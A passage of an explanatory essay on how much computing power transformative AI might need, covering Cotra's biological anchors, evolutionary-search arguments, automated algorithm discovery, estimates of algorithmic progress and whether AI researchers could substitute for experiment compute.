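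Suppose N is about 10¹⁴. If judging a change takes 30 seconds of experience, as it might for predicting the next words of a text, training takes 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. If it takes about eight hours, the total is 3 × 10³⁴. If it takes a year, as it might for the skill of learning a new profession, the total is 3 × 10³⁷. Nobody had a good way to measure H, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

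The remaining anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, because evolution searched for short sets of instructions that build large brains. Cotra checked this assumption using the mouse, whose genome is about as long as ours. If the assumption were right, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP should produce a model that has a fraction of a mouse's brainpower and learns new video games quickly. That much computing was affordable in 2020, but nobody had such a model.

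The table gives each anchor's median, taken from a summary by Epoch AI, and the probability Cotra assigned to that anchor. The last column shows how long 20 million chips would take if each ran at the H100's peak speed.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability | Time on 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% | 6 days |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 160 years |
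| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 1,600 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 48,000 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 16 million years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 160 billion years |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent probability to all the anchors being too low. The same chips could perform the 10²⁴ operations of the unadjusted lifetime estimate in less than a minute.

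The 2021 model by Eth and colleagues uses Cotra's anchors but chooses among them according to the method for building AGI. Approaches that imitate how people learn, such as neuromorphic AGI, use the lifetime anchor, evolutionary algorithms use the evolution anchor, and deep learning uses a weighted mixture. The model also includes a non-biological anchor, which extends the trend in deep learning's test scores until it reaches human level. People who believe that small improvements in intelligence are easy to find near the human level give more weight to the lower anchors.

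### Where today's training runs stand

Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 500 times the raw lifetime figure, and half the lifetime figure after Cotra's thousandfold adjustment. The median for the short-horizon anchor is 200,000 times larger than Grok 4's training run, and the evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. Companies seldom publish such figures, but outside guesses for the largest models of 2026 are a little above 10²⁷ FLOP.

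Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). At that rate, getting from Grok 4 to the short-horizon median would take a little under eight years. Crossing the factor of 10¹⁷ between one lifetime and all of evolution would take about 24 years, because 5²⁴ is about 6 × 10¹⁶.

Growth at that rate cannot last so long. It comes from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that total growth could slow after 2027, when runs become as long as is practical. The cost of a training run has also been rising 3.5-fold per year. If that continued for 24 years, the cost would rise from $1 million to about $10¹⁹, or 100,000 times the world's annual output.

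Computing capacity can still grow considerably in the near term. Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027 (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could perform nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, well above the adjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁷.

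Cotra thought that if 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP were enough to train transformative AI, companies would already have tried it. Since 2020, they have worked through most of that range, so the models they built now provide direct evidence in place of her argument from their inaction. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because training over short horizons had come to seem more likely to be enough. Her table is also based on 2020 algorithms, and better ones have since reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance.

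### Evolution as a substitute for insight

The evolution anchor requires more computing than anyone could afford, but it is relevant to Eth's suggestion that brute force could produce an AGI its makers hardly understand. David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had both argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, can probably do so too.

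Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that creating intelligence cannot be extremely hard if blind evolution managed it, so clever people will find their own way to do it. This argument depends on some independent reason to believe that engineers can succeed. The second, which can be checked with arithmetic, is that computers will become fast enough to repeat evolution's search, so the engineers' cleverness hardly matters.

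Shulman and Bostrom estimated that all living insects have about 10²⁴ neurons in total, raised the figure to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals, and asked how much computing it would take to simulate a billion years of activity in that many neurons within one year. Their estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on the detail of the simulation, though multiplying their own inputs puts the lower end nearer 10³⁴. At that rate, even the least detailed simulation would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations over the year, which is close to Cotra's total. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and they calculated that another century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough to run the simulation.

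Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and much of it produced things like immune systems and parasites instead. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and animals often died before their ability to learn could help them. Engineers can select for intelligence directly and make their tests gradually harder. They can also keep populations small, whereas the number of worms on Earth depends on how many the planet can feed. And they can stop testing a candidate after a few minutes instead of running it for a full lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom say these savings could reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know".

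Cutting the computing needed for the evolutionary route by a factor of 10⁵ would still leave it hopeless, while a factor of 10²⁵ would bring it below what training a chatbot takes. Each cut also requires some understanding, because a person has to know what to select for, which tests measure it and how small a population can safely be. The route therefore becomes a weaker example of building AGI with hardware and no research as the computing it needs falls.

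Simulating the environment in which animals evolved would add to the estimate, and doing so in microscopic detail would be infeasible. Robots could use the real world, but then evolution would have to run in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating its important steps might take millions of years. They think a much simpler artificial environment would probably work better. Cotra counted only brains, but the 2021 team added a term for the environment, because a nematode's nervous system does so little that simulating the soil around it might take more computing.

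### What our own existence cannot tell us

Both arguments from evolution assume that evolving intelligence was not extraordinarily hard. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the fact that it happened on Earth doesn't show this. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced a species as intelligent as humans, everyone who asked how hard it is for intelligence to evolve would live on a planet where it had, because the other planets would have nobody to ask. We would therefore see that intelligence evolved here whether that was easy or nearly impossible.

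How much this observation selection effect matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random person from whichever group exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so this cancels the first effect and leaves the odds even.

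The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more observers like us. Many people distrust the assumption because it settles the question almost without evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

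Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we need evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own line, but not that anything similar evolved in others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever separately. It is therefore probably not very hard for animals like these to evolve from ones with simple nervous systems. This evidence does not show how hard it was for nervous systems to originate, since all these animals share that origin, or to get from abilities like a crow's to ours.

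Timing provides a second clue. Suppose a burglar has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. Robin Hanson and Brandon Carter showed that in these cases all the very hard locks take about equally long, even if some are much harder than others, and that the time left at the end is about as long as one of those locks took. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. If evolution had needed hundreds of extremely unlikely steps, we would expect much less time to remain. Shulman and Bostrom conclude from Hanson's calculations that there were probably fewer than eight such steps, with at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

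This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. In the successful cases, a lock that takes a million years to open on average looks the same as one that takes ten hours. Shulman and Bostrom judge that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. Their judgement is strongest for a builder who starts from something like neurons, as the makers of artificial neural networks do.

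The 2021 model turns these considerations into a calculation for the evolutionary route:

required compute = (brain activity + simulated surroundings) × luck ÷ speed-up

Luck here is the number of planets that would have to start with simple nervous systems for one of them to produce human-level intelligence. To take invented figures, if the brains and the surroundings each take 10⁴¹ FLOP, one planet in 100 succeeds, and engineers save a factor of 10¹², the total is 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, less than Cotra's median for short-horizon neural networks. If engineers save a factor of only 10⁵, the total is 2 × 10³⁸. Since nobody knows the luck or the engineers' saving to within many orders of magnitude, the evolution anchor is much better support for the claim that some amount of computing would be enough than for any particular amount.

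### The hard paths hypothesis

More computing would not help if the search ran in the wrong environment. The 2021 team called this worry the hard paths hypothesis, which says that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence. In a simulated world where quick reflexes win, evolving for longer produces quicker reflexes. The hypothesis also applies to deep learning, because a network may learn only the narrow skills that its data or games reward.

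The team gave several reasons why it might be true. Something unusual about Earth may have favoured intelligence here. Intelligence may develop only in creatures with bodies that must navigate a physical world. This would rule out most of the abstract, low-compute environments that engineers prefer. A learner may also need its challenges in the right order, as in a school curriculum. However, many people in machine learning expect that training on several kinds of data at once, such as text, images and sound, can replace a body.

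A builder whose search fails by chance can repeat it with more computing, but one whose search fails because the environment is unsuitable has to design a better environment. That is why the 2021 model lists environments and data separately from hardware. Designing a good environment can count as AI research in Eth's broad sense, but even a brute-force search requires it.

### What automated search has found so far

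Computer scientists have used genetic algorithms, Eth's own example of brute force, for decades. One well-known success designed a small, oddly bent antenna that NASA flew on its Space Technology 5 satellites in 2006. The program scored each candidate shape in a simulation of radio waves. Engineers had already decided how a string of numbers would describe a bent wire, which changes the program could make and what counted as a good antenna. Every genetic algorithm requires these choices, and in a large search space, whether the search succeeds depends on them.

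Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to leave as little as possible to human judgement in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Their search started from empty programs and built learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices. It rediscovered small neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method of training them, which traces each error back through the network to find which parameters to change. As the algorithms evolved further on simple image tasks, the search added refinements researchers already knew. The team found good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10¹² candidates, so purely random guessing would have failed.

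Even this search relied on a good deal of human design. The team divided every program into three parts, for setting up the memory, making predictions and learning from the result. They also chose the operations, the kinds of mutation and the tasks, which they kept small so that the computer could test thousands of programs per second. The search reached roughly the state of the field in the late 1980s, with a few later improvements. It did not find anything like the large language models that existed when the paper appeared.

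In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a narrower search, for a reinforcement learning rule. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, and people normally write the rule that determines how a program changes after each success or failure. The team's system, DiscoRL, replaces that rule with a second neural network, which uses the learner's actions, predictions and rewards to compute what its outputs should have been. Many learners practised on many games while the system kept adjusting the second network so that they earned more reward. The resulting rule did better on 57 Atari video games than the best rules people had written, and it also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it.

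Here hardware replaced some research, because the system found a better learning rule than specialists had written in decades of work. But specialists still built both networks, chose the games and used an ordinary, human-made learning method to improve the second network. They also decided in advance what some of the learner's predictions would mean. In each game, the score measured exactly how well the system was doing.

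AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches for better computer programs. Alexander Novikov and colleagues described it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system uses the best versions as starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, from 1969, used 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models.

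A user of AlphaEvolve has to supply a starting program and a test. A larger but less visible human contribution is the enormous amount of code and mathematics that its language models learned from. This training makes their suggestions much better than random mutations, so AlphaEvolve is poor evidence about blind search. It shows how much further a given amount of computing goes when a search builds on earlier research.

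All these systems depend on a quick and reliable score. Radio simulations, image labels, game points and counts of multiplications provide one, but nobody has an equally good score for general intelligence. A search requires distinguishing slightly better candidates from slightly worse ones millions of times, but a test of whether a program could run a company or found a new science would be slow and open to cheating. The hard paths hypothesis is much the same claim about environments.

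### The bitter lesson and a reply

The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks that researchers keep overrating their own insight. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Chess researchers tried to build in what grandmasters know, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves. In Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods that relied on human knowledge did well at first and then lost to search or learning on faster machines. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers enjoy putting their knowledge into programs.

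If Sutton is right, progress depends mainly on hardware and much research is wasted. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that researchers still relied on human ingenuity but applied it elsewhere. He pointed out that the networks behind the breakthrough in image recognition have a human idea built into them, that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Without it, a network would have to learn to recognise a cat separately in every position. People also choose each network's structure and prepare its data.

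Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton counts the same built-in idea among the few simple notions that modern networks need. He also wants researchers to keep working, but on methods that can discover things for themselves. His history shows that building in knowledge of chess or speech sounds was a poor use of researchers' effort, but not that computing is enough without general methods, which people had to find.

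The history of neural networks supports both men. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986, but other methods often did better for much of the next 25 years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues used it to train the network that won the ImageNet competition, on two graphics cards made for video games. Backpropagation had needed data and faster hardware to succeed, as Sutton would expect. Yet earlier supercomputers were far more powerful than those two cards, and nobody had used them to produce such a network. AutoML-Zero recovered backpropagation by search only after people had been using it for more than thirty years.

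## How far better algorithms can replace hardware

Better algorithms can achieve the same results with fewer chips. Eth's claim depends partly on how many chips they can replace, and whether they can still replace as many when few chips are available.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures a new method by the training compute it saves. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs only C/f(C) to reach the same level, then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. The gain is a function of C because a method may save a larger proportion of compute in a large training run than in a small one.

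For example, suppose the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²³. Then f(10²⁴) is 4. A company with enough chips for 10²⁴ FLOP could keep the saving, or it could spend the full amount on the new method and get a better model. If the gain is 4 at every scale, that model will be as good as one the old method would produce with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This larger number is the run's effective compute:

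effective compute = physical compute × compute-equivalent gain

If the gain varies with scale, a run with physical compute K has the effective compute E that solves E/f(E) = K, where f(E) is the gain at E. For example, if the gain rose from 4 at 10²⁴ FLOP to 6 at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company's 10²⁴ FLOP of physical compute would be equivalent to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Most studies measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p. At a loss of 5.3, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, because e^5.3 is about 200.

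### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate, from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Using data on hundreds of earlier models, they fitted an equation in which loss falls with model size, the amount of training text and time. They attributed the effect of time to better algorithms.

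Ho's team pointed out that companies adopted better algorithms and larger training runs in the same years, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. The team also noted that its method can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text, so the 22,000 figure includes both.

Whitfill (2025) identified a third problem with the equation in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation treats all laboratories in a given year as equally good, although some have better algorithms and each chooses the size of its runs knowing how good its algorithms are. Suppose a company with excellent algorithms beats its rivals with a modest amount of data and stops there, while a weaker rival uses far more data to keep up. Their models have similar losses, so extra data seems to achieve little, and the equation attributes too much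 of the improvement to the passing years. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation attributes too little to the passing years.

Whitfill simplifies the equation to

ln(loss) = constant − β ln(data) − γ × year

where β measures how much extra data helps and γ how much each passing year helps. The rate of algorithmic progress is γ/β, so anyone who underestimates β exaggerates progress. Experiments that vary the data and keep the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that the study's rate is about nine times too high. The rate is an exponent, so this would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13 percent a year. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for other reasons, and Ho's team attributes the difference to the sizes of the models in its data.

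One way around the problem is to compare models that a single company trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then used three generations of Meta's Llama models to see how capability rises with compute alone. Their equation is

capability = k ln(compute) + b

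where b rises as methods improve. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year among leading models, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k differed between the generations, and the possible yearly factors ran from 1 to 50.

Ho reviewed the whole literature on algorithmic progress for Epoch AI in 2026 and found error ranges stretching from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some simple comparisons give absurd results, such as the 244-million-fold (5¹²) yearly improvement implied by GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A better comparison pairs GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used the same training compute and did much better on a broad test of knowledge. It suggests a two- to fivefold improvement a year. Ho's best guess for all stages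 of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent probability that the rate is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three lower estimates of threefold or fourfold a year, one of them by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

The newest data don't settle how far better algorithms can replace hardware. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which is a model's loss after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A burst of better algorithms could explain the acceleration. A post on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), offers a more ordinary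 explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then benefited from larger runs and two years of accumulated research at the same time.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect changes a company makes to a model after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

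The amount of hardware AGI would need depends heavily on where in Ho's range the true rate of improvement falls. Cotra's median estimate for a neural network trained over short horizons was 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods. Six years of tenfold gains a year would cut this to 10²⁶, a fifth of what Grok 4 took. Twofold gains would leave it at about 1.6 × 10³⁰, enough to occupy 20 million H100s for two and a half years. Fiftyfold gains would cut it to about 6 × 10²¹, which a single H100 at peak speed could complete in two and a half months. These estimates also assume that gains from models already trained would carry over to 10³² FLOP, a scale at which nobody has tried either the old methods or the new ones.

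### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested that assumption on a small scale by building old and new designs themselves. The new design was a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. The old one was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual choice for language before Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, while a transformer relates each token directly to all the earlier ones and can process a whole passage at once.

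They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put older components back one at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling the signals inside the network before each step instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of marking each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for slowing down the learning changed it by less than 5 percent.

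These savings overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the newer components would give a 3.55-fold gain, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. The team compares this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Everything the team tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, came to a 7.9-fold gain. Generous allowances for improvements they could not test raised the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

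They then tested whether the gain grows with scale. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate for each design separately. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4.

The gap widens because the two designs follow different curves. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict language perfectly, and the team put this part at 1.9. For the rest they found

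transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

On these curves, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so the small improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

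A second change, in how builders divide compute between model size and training text, also helps more in larger runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised builders to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With 100 times the compute, this meant making the model 29 times larger but using only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow about equally, which here means roughly tenfold each. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The older advice does little harm in the small runs that Kaplan's team studied, but it does more harm as runs grow.

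Gundlach and colleagues extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM is about 3,360-fold, which they divide as follows.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
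| All the other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Two changes whose gains depend on scale account for 88 percent of the reconstructed progress, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that a decade of Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would bring.

If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions came from running a few inventions on ever larger computers. Progress can even appear when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The models all have the same design, but each year's model is trained with more compute. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

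### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest of these training runs used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves must be extrapolated about five orders of magnitude to reach the compute used in 2023. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. The first version of the paper, which extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP, estimated a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so tuning LSTMs carefully might narrow the gap.

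The team did not experiment with training data, and its history of algorithmic progress stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of model training. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the remaining progress. He also points out that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that improvement.

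The team may also have understated how much depends on scale. It counted mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites two studies that found larger gains, of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model too weak ever to succeed gets no rewards to learn from.

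### Gains without more compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues asked whether language models would keep improving if nobody could get more computing power. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps small and large training runs about equally. A compute-dependent advance helps large runs but does little for small ones, or even harms them.

They trained two small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model. Two compute-dependent advances both simplify how a transformer relates tokens to each other. They cut the smaller model's efficiency to 0.67 and 0.52 of the original, but the larger model's only to 0.93 and 0.96.

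Sanderson and colleagues conclude that a freeze on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. Their results support this, but the amount of progress is modest. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so a 3.5-fold gain equals about nine months of that growth. The same three advances gave only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their gains don't depend on compute. The compute-dependent advances were catching up with the original design but never beat it, so other evidence is needed to show how much they help at larger scales.

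A method that helps mainly in large runs may still take little compute to discover. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which one H100 running at peak speed could do in less than an hour. It was already at least 20 times as efficient at translation as the best earlier system. However, Gundlach and colleagues warn that other such methods may look unimpressive in small trials, in which case only a laboratory with plenty of compute will notice them.

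### Developers with less hardware

US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, so these laboratories are a natural test of how far better algorithms can replace hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in late 2024, in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours, on better chips, to train a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. However, DeepSeek's most effective innovations, including a mixture-of-experts design, work best at scale, according to a summary of the Sanderson study for Epoch AI. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

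By September 2026, DeepSeek had become the less efficient developer in a similar comparison. Magic, a company that builds coding agents, does not have the 100,000 chips that the largest laboratories have. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. With ten times that compute, for about $4 million, Magic beat every openly available pretrained model at predicting unseen text. Magic estimates that matching this result with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

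The saving depends on the test and the model used for comparison. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was 45-fold for predicting research papers and 127-fold for mathematical reasoning. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was only 15-fold for mathematical reasoning. All these comparisons use models that have only been pretrained, so they do not show how much Magic would save on a finished product.

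Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, complicates any comparison between a leader and a follower. The usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Including the teacher's training brings the total to 103 percent, so a developer without a teacher would have saved no compute.

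If distillation saved DeepSeek-V3 as large a share of compute as it saved DistilBERT, that would more than account for DeepSeek-V3's elevenfold advantage over Llama in chip hours. The comparison therefore can't show how much DeepSeek's algorithms contributed. Ho thinks fast software progress and distillation could explain how DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less compute. Magic's count also covers only the training of its own model, so it would leave out the compute used for any other model that helped produce the data.

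Distillation matters more for competition between companies than for Eth's claim. It lets a smaller training run match the capability of an earlier, larger one, but it does not raise the highest level reached, and the developers of the first AGI will have no existing AGI to distill.

### Old algorithms on new hardware

Research has greatly reduced the hardware needed for a given result, but a builder can't count on it to make up for having very little hardware. The same advances that give a 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would give a 20-fold gain to a laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP. If AGI requires large training runs, a small laboratory probably can't fully exploit the methods most useful for building it.

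Better hardware would also have been a poor substitute for better algorithms. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would do about as well as a modern transformer trained with 4 × 10¹⁹, so more than 99 percent of the compute would be wasted. Extrapolating the curves much further, to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4, implies that an LSTM would only match a transformer trained with about 7 × 10²², well below what GPT-3 used in 2020. FLOP counts also understate the LSTM's disadvantage, because it has to process each passage in order and so can't use a chip's parallel circuits as fully as a transformer can.

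This is good evidence that research is necessary in practice, since nobody could afford enough chips to make up for such waste. It does not show that research would be necessary with unlimited hardware. The LSTM's curve keeps falling, and with enough compute it would reach any loss above 1.9. If the old methods stopped improving before they reached the target, no amount of hardware could make up for the missing research. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this case, in which the old method would need infinite compute and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Their LSTMs showed no sign of levelling off, but the largest had only 20.5 million parameters.

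## How far computing power can replace human researchers

Eth could list hardware and AI research as separate inputs in 2017 because people did the research. Once AI systems can do part of it, a laboratory can get more research by buying chips to run them, so the two inputs are no longer fully separate. How far chips can replace researchers depends largely on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

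### A loop with fixed hardware

Suppose a laboratory can run 10,000 copies of an AI that does research as well as a person. The copies find a method that halves the inference compute each one needs, so the same chips can run 20,000 copies, which then look for the next improvement. If progress keeps accelerating this way while the hardware stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

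The loop slows down if the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the number of copies, or if the copies run short of training data. A shortage of compute for experiments may also slow it, because researchers have to test their ideas and running more copies does not give the laboratory more compute for tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe both views of this limit. One is that researchers with more time to think can choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones, so extra thought can replace some compute. Skeptics answer that someone eventually has to test the ideas in large runs, because thinking can't replace the results.

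### The elasticity of substitution

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu apply it to research effort F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is the combined thinking of people and AI systems (economists call it labor), and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, meaning that a shortage of either limits F, and substitutes if σ is above 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

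The table shows how research effort changes when labor rises from 1 to 1,000 and compute stays at 1, with equal weights (γ = 0.5). Effort starts at 1 in every row.

| Elasticity σ | Labor at 10 | Labor at 100 | Labor at 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the inner exponents equal −1, so a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. No further increase in labor would raise the multiple to 2 unless computing power also increased. At an elasticity of 2.58, the same thousandfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by 330.

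The high elasticity estimate, 2.58, can't be right at the extremes. With no experiment compute, the formula still gives 1,000 researchers an output of 322, though nobody could improve a neural network much without ever training one. An estimate above 1 can at best hold for the range of conditions in which laboratories have worked.

### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down will shift towards whichever input has become cheaper, and it will shift further if the inputs replace each other easily. In symbols,

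ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

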